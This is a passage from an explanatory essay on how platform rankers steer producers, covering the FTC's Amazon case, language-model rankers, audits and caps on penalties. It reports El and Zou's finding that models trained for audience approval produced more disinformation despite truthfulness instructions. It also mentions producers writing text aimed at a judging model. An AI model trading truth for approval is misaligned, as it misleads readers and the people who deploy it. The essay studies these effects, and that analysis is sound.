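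The courts have not yet decided who is right. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 after a four-year investigation. A federal judge dismissed some of the states' claims a year later but let the case continue (Fortune, 2024). MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* gives 29 March as the new trial date. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether that date can hold, because a California judge has called the planned January start of the state's own trial unrealistic. As of 30 November 2026, *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) still listed 29 March as the start of the federal trial, which a judge will decide without a jury.

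The case also lacks a complete baseline. Law360 reported that in March 2025 the FTC told the judge it could describe only pieces of what the market would look like without the alleged penalties. The lawsuit doesn't seem to have helped sellers much either. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports that sellers think Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the lawsuit began.

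### Rankers that read, and producers that are machines

Language models could make rankers much better at judging posts. A filter that looks for phrases misses a headline that only implies its exaggeration, but a language model may catch it from the sentence's meaning. In the earlier example of a producer who disguises sensational posts, the platform had to catch more than 46% of the disguised posts to make honesty the better choice for the producer, and a good language model might catch that many.

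If one model judges every post, its mistakes affect everybody at once, and producers can write passages aimed at the model instead of the reader. A company could also change its policy by editing a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "show less criticism of the government", which would be easier to do quietly than rewriting a ranking system.

X's "For You" feed is not yet good evidence about rankers that judge what a post means, even though its ranking model borrows its design from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to heise online, the system uses that design to predict reactions from a viewer's past behaviour, which is different from reading each post and deciding whether people ought to see it.

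Producers are also starting to use AI, which can adapt much faster than a person. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. For each of 1,024 news articles, a model wrote competing social media posts. Twenty simulated readers, all played by another language model, chose the post they preferred and explained why. The model then trained on the winning posts and the readers' comments. El and Zou did the same with sales pitches and election campaign messages, and used a third model to look for falsehoods.

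| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% |

The rates rose in five of the six comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation highlighted in the paper's summary is the figure for Qwen. With Llama, disinformation fell by 28.9%, although Llama's posts also became more popular. So competition for attention can reward falsehood, but doesn't always.

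The main weakness of El and Zou's study is that its readers were simulated. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This suggests the gains in persuasion partly carry over to humans. They did not run this check on social media posts, where the change in disinformation was largest.

For a platform, the speed at which the models adapt matters as much as the falsehoods. These models changed their writing after one pass through about a thousand examples, and a company could repeat that training every week with real view counts. An operation that posts hundreds of times a day can also detect a secret demotion within hours, as the earlier calculation showed. When models respond strongly and quickly, retraining may never settle, as in the penalty example.

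### Evidence that steering is weak

Most measurements so far suggest that platforms influence people much less than these arguments assume. Large boosts in reach raised output by a few percent. News outlets barely changed their topics in response to engagement, and those that Facebook demoted for four years kept posting news. The Nextdoor trials found no change in what members wrote when they saw fewer offensive remarks, although the trials could have missed a modest change.

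Opinions may also be hard to change. Users in the *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* experiment saw far less toxic content, but a later survey found no difference in their political attitudes. This is a reason to doubt Chen and Zaman's simulation, in which many small shifts in opinion add up over a year, although a survey can miss small changes.

Producers can change what they do without changing their minds. For example, a seller who loses the Buy Box has a good reason to change a price.

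Selection also works without persuasion. In Italy, unequal cuts in reach would have raised the extremist accounts' share of views from 12% to about 21% even if nobody had changed how much they posted. A platform that can barely influence any single producer may still strongly influence which producers people see. There is some reason to doubt that platforms can covertly change opinions, but much less reason to doubt that they can steer by money or by deciding who gets an audience.

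### Safeguards

One way to detect steering is to keep a comparison group whose feeds the platform doesn't rank. Carroll and colleagues (2022) treat the tastes that people would develop under random recommendations as "natural", and flag a ranker that moves tastes far from that baseline. They accept that this will also flag harmless changes. Random order isn't neutral in practice. When the Indian platform in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* tried it, people spent 35% less time there. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever posts most often.

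A platform also learns little about how ranking affects producers by giving some viewers an unranked feed. If 5% of viewers have one, producers still get 95% of their reach from the ranked feed and will adapt to that. The platform would have to pair a set of producers with a set of viewers, as Yao and colleagues did, and keep the pairing for months.

A platform can measure what demotion does to producers with an author-side trial, in which it spares a random group from a penalty and follows both groups, including those who quit. If the standard deviation of posts per producer is three times the average, the trial needs about 360,000 producers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% change in output, and about 14,400 for a 10% change. Large platforms can run either trial, but a small one would struggle with the first.

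These trials also produce the information a ranker needs to steer producers better. A company could reduce this risk by letting one team measure the effects on producers and keeping the results out of the ranker's training data. Krueger and colleagues tried a technical version of this idea by moving each learning program between copies of its environment, so that it would not be there to benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their small tests but failed in the simulated news recommender.

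Limits on penalties are simpler, though the type of limit matters. In Chen and Zaman's simulation, a cap of 5% on the average cut still allowed large shifts in opinion, because the platform concentrated its cuts on a few important links. When the platform could instead hide less than half of the posts on any one link, it could hardly change opinions. A similar rule for producers would cap how much reach any one account can lose and make the penalty expire unless somebody renews it. But mild penalties may not deter anyone. In the earlier model of clickbait, removing 40% of the credit for tricks changed nothing, while removing 60% ended them.

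Outside auditors could check whether a platform respects such limits, but they would need more than counts of demoted accounts by party, language or region. They would need to know whose posts the platform hid from whom, which only the platform can tell them. Dean and colleagues argue that mathematical models of how people and AI systems shape one another can help with such monitoring because they specify what to measure. Auditors should also ask what the ranker optimises and over what period, since the same demotion has different risks under a weekly goal than under a yearly one.

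Some of this work is possible without the company's help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to rearrange volunteers' search results. Consistently moving the first result down could cut its clicks by as much as 66%. They then imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. Allowing for a somewhat smaller effect in second place, Google could redirect about

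0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic. The first three numbers are assumptions, and the result is power over visitors, not over what the site publishes. But a regulator could use the same method to decide which platforms deserve an audit first.

Making it easier to leave a platform would directly reduce its power, at least in Hardt and colleagues' model. Producers who could take their followers with them would have less reason to obey a bad rule. Amazon's alleged policy makes leaving harder, because a rival store has trouble attracting shoppers if sellers are afraid to offer lower prices there.
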